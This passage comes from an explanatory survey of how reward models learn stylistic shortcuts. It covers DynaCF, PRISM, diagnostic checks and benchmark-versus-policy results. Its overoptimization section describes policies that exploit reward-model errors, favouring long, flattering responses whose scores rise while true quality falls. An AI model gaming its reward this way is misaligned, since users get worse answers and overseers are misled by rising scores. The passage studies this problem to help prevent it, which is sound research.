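Another approach keeps the original pairs but gives less weight to those that the reward model seems to rank by surface features. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to make several edited versions of each chosen response. The rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition or tone down confident wording. In mathematics and code, an edit must keep every number. Training then adds four steps for each pair:

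1. Compute the margin m of the original pair, and the margin mₖ after replacing the chosen response with its k-th edited version.
2. Compute the sensitivity s, which is the average of |m − mₖ| plus a constant times the share of edits that make the margin negative.
3. Set the pair's weight to max(0.1, 1 − s).
4. Multiply the pair's Bradley-Terry loss by this weight.

Suppose the chosen response scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one, but only 0.3 higher without its headings. If this is the only edit, s is 0.5 and the pair gets half its weight. A pair whose margin doesn't change keeps its full weight.

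Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The table includes the easy items of RM-Bench, where the correct response is more elaborate, and the hard items, where the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

| Base model and loss | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Difference | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
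|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 50.0 | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 40.5 | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 36.0 | 87.5% | 68.0% |

DynaCF reduced the difference by 18% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one, so style still matters a great deal. DynaCF also raised training costs by about 12%.

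The weights have to be updated as the model learns. Weights computed once before training lowered the 4B model's overall RM-Bench score from 69.0% to 66.4%, while continual updates raised it to 73.1%. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model has not yet formed the preferences that the edits are meant to test.

Adding the edited responses as extra training pairs, each ranked above the original distractor, lowered the average over the three benchmarks from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%, still above the 71.9% for ordinary training. Using the edits only to set the weights therefore worked slightly better, though differences this small need repeated runs to confirm.

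DynaCF edits only the chosen responses, which is a serious limitation for constructed data. If a language model leaves an awkward phrase in every distractor, editing the chosen response will not reveal that the reward model relies on that phrase. The sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores. An average shift of 0.9 is enough to reduce a pair to the minimum weight, and shifts tend to grow with margins during training. Part of the benefit may therefore come from limiting large margins in general. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with the reward models.

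### Penalising a list of known shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose the features in advance and discourage the reward model from using them. Their method is also called PRISM, but it is unrelated to the method for reasoning steps described earlier. The features include length, the share of distinct words, and GPT-4o's ratings of flattery, creativity and helpfulness. Write fⱼ for the value of feature j. The loss is

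−log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ correlation(r, fⱼ)²

where K measures how similar the two responses are on these features:

K = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−[fⱼ(chosen) − fⱼ(distractor)]² / ωⱼ²)

The weights αⱼ sum to 1, and ωⱼ sets how quickly similarity falls as the values move apart. K is close to 1 if the responses match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ greatly on all of them. Subtracting λ₁K reduces the effective margin of a well-matched pair, which increases its gradient weight. Because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the increase is at most 11%. The second term acts on the shortcuts more directly by penalising any correlation between the scores and a feature within a training batch.

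That penalty term has a weakness, because a batch contains many different prompts. The pairwise loss leaves the average score for each prompt undetermined, so a reward model could prefer the longer response to every prompt and still avoid the penalty by giving lower scores overall to prompts that tend to receive long responses.

Average scores vary between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 prompts at their median length, and all 17 released reward models it tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts. Including creativity and helpfulness among the features is also questionable, because a good reward model should often reward them.

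With Llama-3 8B, the method scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base and similar data. Ye and colleagues also report that its scores barely correlated with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench. But a version based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.6% on the easy items and 46.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 43.7 points, compared with 31.0 for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, an earlier reward model of the same size. The new model evidently still relies on style. The correlations don't show this, either because they mix different prompts or because the list of features leaves out formatting.

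Ye and colleagues also used their reward model to do best-of-8 sampling and to label pairs for DPO. The resulting policies had higher AlpacaEval win rates than those based on RRM, ODIN or an ordinary reward model.

### Checks that a developer can run

One can detect some shortcuts before training a policy. One way is to train a small reward model on the responses without the prompts. If it predicts held-out labels almost as well as a model that sees the prompts, the labels mostly depend on something visible in the responses. This check would reveal a fixed opening phrase like the one Liu and colleagues planted to test RRM. Accurate predictions do not prove that there is a shortcut, however, because some real faults, such as a false multiplication, are also visible without the prompt.

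The closest published test swaps the prompt instead of hiding it. *Poolwise* kept the response fixed and checked whether the original prompt scored higher than three related ones, which it did 94 to 97% of the time. But when a fixed reply replaced the response, two of the seven models still scored the original prompt highest 43% and 47% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. For these two models, some of the apparent match between prompt and response came from the prompt alone.

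The RMGAP benchmark avoids this problem by always comparing responses to the same prompt. In one example, Zhou and Li use a terse, formal definition of armed robbery, which suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one, which suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Since each response is the better one for its own prompt, a reward model that ignores the prompt gets exactly half of these comparisons right.

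Length is easy to check by counting how often the chosen response is longer. A developer can then match the lengths, retrain, and see whether the result changes. Wang, Chen and colleagues did this in *More is Less* (2025), using DPO on safety data. The chosen responses came from an existing dataset, and the policy wrote the distractors. They tested the policy on 100 jailbreak prompts and had GPT-4o rate how harmful its replies were. The attack success rate is the share of replies that received the worst rating.

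Matching the average lengths changed this rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses gave 53%. With 100 prompts, each of these changes could be due to chance. Matching one obvious feature therefore doesn't guarantee that a shortcut is gone.

Developers can use a classifier to search for differences they have not thought of. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated them almost perfectly when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the policy wrote the distractors, but its scores for the two groups overlapped when the policy wrote both.

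Across six policies and seven kinds of data, the attack success rate was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs the classifier can hardly separate have labels too weak or inconsistent to teach much about safety. Near-perfect separation is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used style or quality. The result is easier to interpret if the classifier is restricted to features that have little to do with quality, as Curci and colleagues did with formatting.

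The last check is to have one model write both responses and then to compare the outcome. The table gives attack success rates from the same experiments, averaged over the six policies.

| Chosen response | Distractor | Source of the label | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The policy's | Which model wrote it | 54% |
| Original dataset's | Original dataset's | Human annotators | 26% |
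| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 22% |
| The policy's best | The policy's worst | Reward model | 14% |

The difference between 54% and 14% overstates the benefit of using a single model, because the labelling method changed too. The last two rows both use a reward model for the labels, so the 8-point difference between them is a better estimate. When Wang and colleagues applied the same methods to general prompts, scores on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly differed. Their experiments trained policies directly, so the effect on a separate reward model remains untested.

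### How a policy exploits errors in the scores

If reinforcement learning runs long enough, the policy's scores can keep rising while its responses get worse, which is called overoptimization. In the standard early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a separate reference reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the growing gap between the optimised reward model's score and the reference score as the degree of overoptimization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the true preference eventually levels off or falls.

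Best-of-N sampling can have the same effect. Suppose that 60% of a policy's responses are mediocre (true quality 0.5), 39% are good (true quality 1), and 1% are bad but long and flattering (true quality 0). The reward model correctly scores the good responses above the mediocre ones, 2 compared with 0, but it gives the flattering ones a 4.

| Samples per prompt | Average score of the selected response | Average true quality |
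|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 2.30 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 2.95 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 3.85 | 0.08 |

Selecting from four samples clearly improves the responses, because a flattering one rarely appears. With 256 samples, at least one flattering response appears for 92% of prompts, and the reward model always picks one. This reward model would still get a perfect score on a benchmark that compares only good and mediocre responses.

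The problem persists in recent work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) based the reward on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and measured true quality separately. In a medical experiment, quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score on the training reward kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A common remedy is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This is unlikely to help with shortcuts in the distractors, because reward models trained on the same pairs will tend to learn the same shortcuts.

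### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the policy's quality

Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B (unrelated to the RRM method for random distractors), whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each judge supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

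A more accurate judge can also produce a worse policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a training algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter judge was highly accurate on a fixed set of responses but gave nearly identical scores to the policy's own responses, which left the algorithm little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied scores and produced the best policy. The paper examined only eight groups of four responses per judge, so this explanation is less certain than the result.

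Another problem with benchmarks is that they mostly contain other models' responses, while reinforcement learning uses a reward model's scores only on what the current policy writes (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025). Consistent with this, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model with a different base from the policy can do badly despite a high benchmark score. They recommend applying the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to the developer's own base model instead of using the released reward model directly.

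Accuracy also treats all errors as equally harmful, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) dispute in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In their simplest model of reinforcement learning, the policy's preference for a response grows at a rate equal to

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose that a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a decent one 30% of the time and poor ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The probability of the decent response grows at a rate of 0.37 and that of the excellent one at 0.014, about 26 times more slowly. The policy can therefore settle on the decent response for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the decent response −1 as well, only the excellent one becomes more likely. The error helps here, which suggests that it is not always harmful when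 a false negative causes a reward model to rank a decent response too low.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on rare responses have little effect, but the guarantee requires the initial probability of those responses to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. A rare response with a very high score can therefore still cause overoptimization in a long training run.

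To test how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy improvement, researchers trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. They also designed a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. In the main experiments, they measured improvement with another reward model, so shortcuts that it shares with the 13 could have affected the results. The pattern was similar when they used a GPT model to judge the policies instead.

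The same theory suggests that rewarding partly correct responses is risky, and a reward model trained on ranked sets will often reward them. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two constraints at once, giving half the reward for meeting only one. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both could then teach it both. When the policy initially met the two constraints about equally often, both kinds of reward tended to work well.
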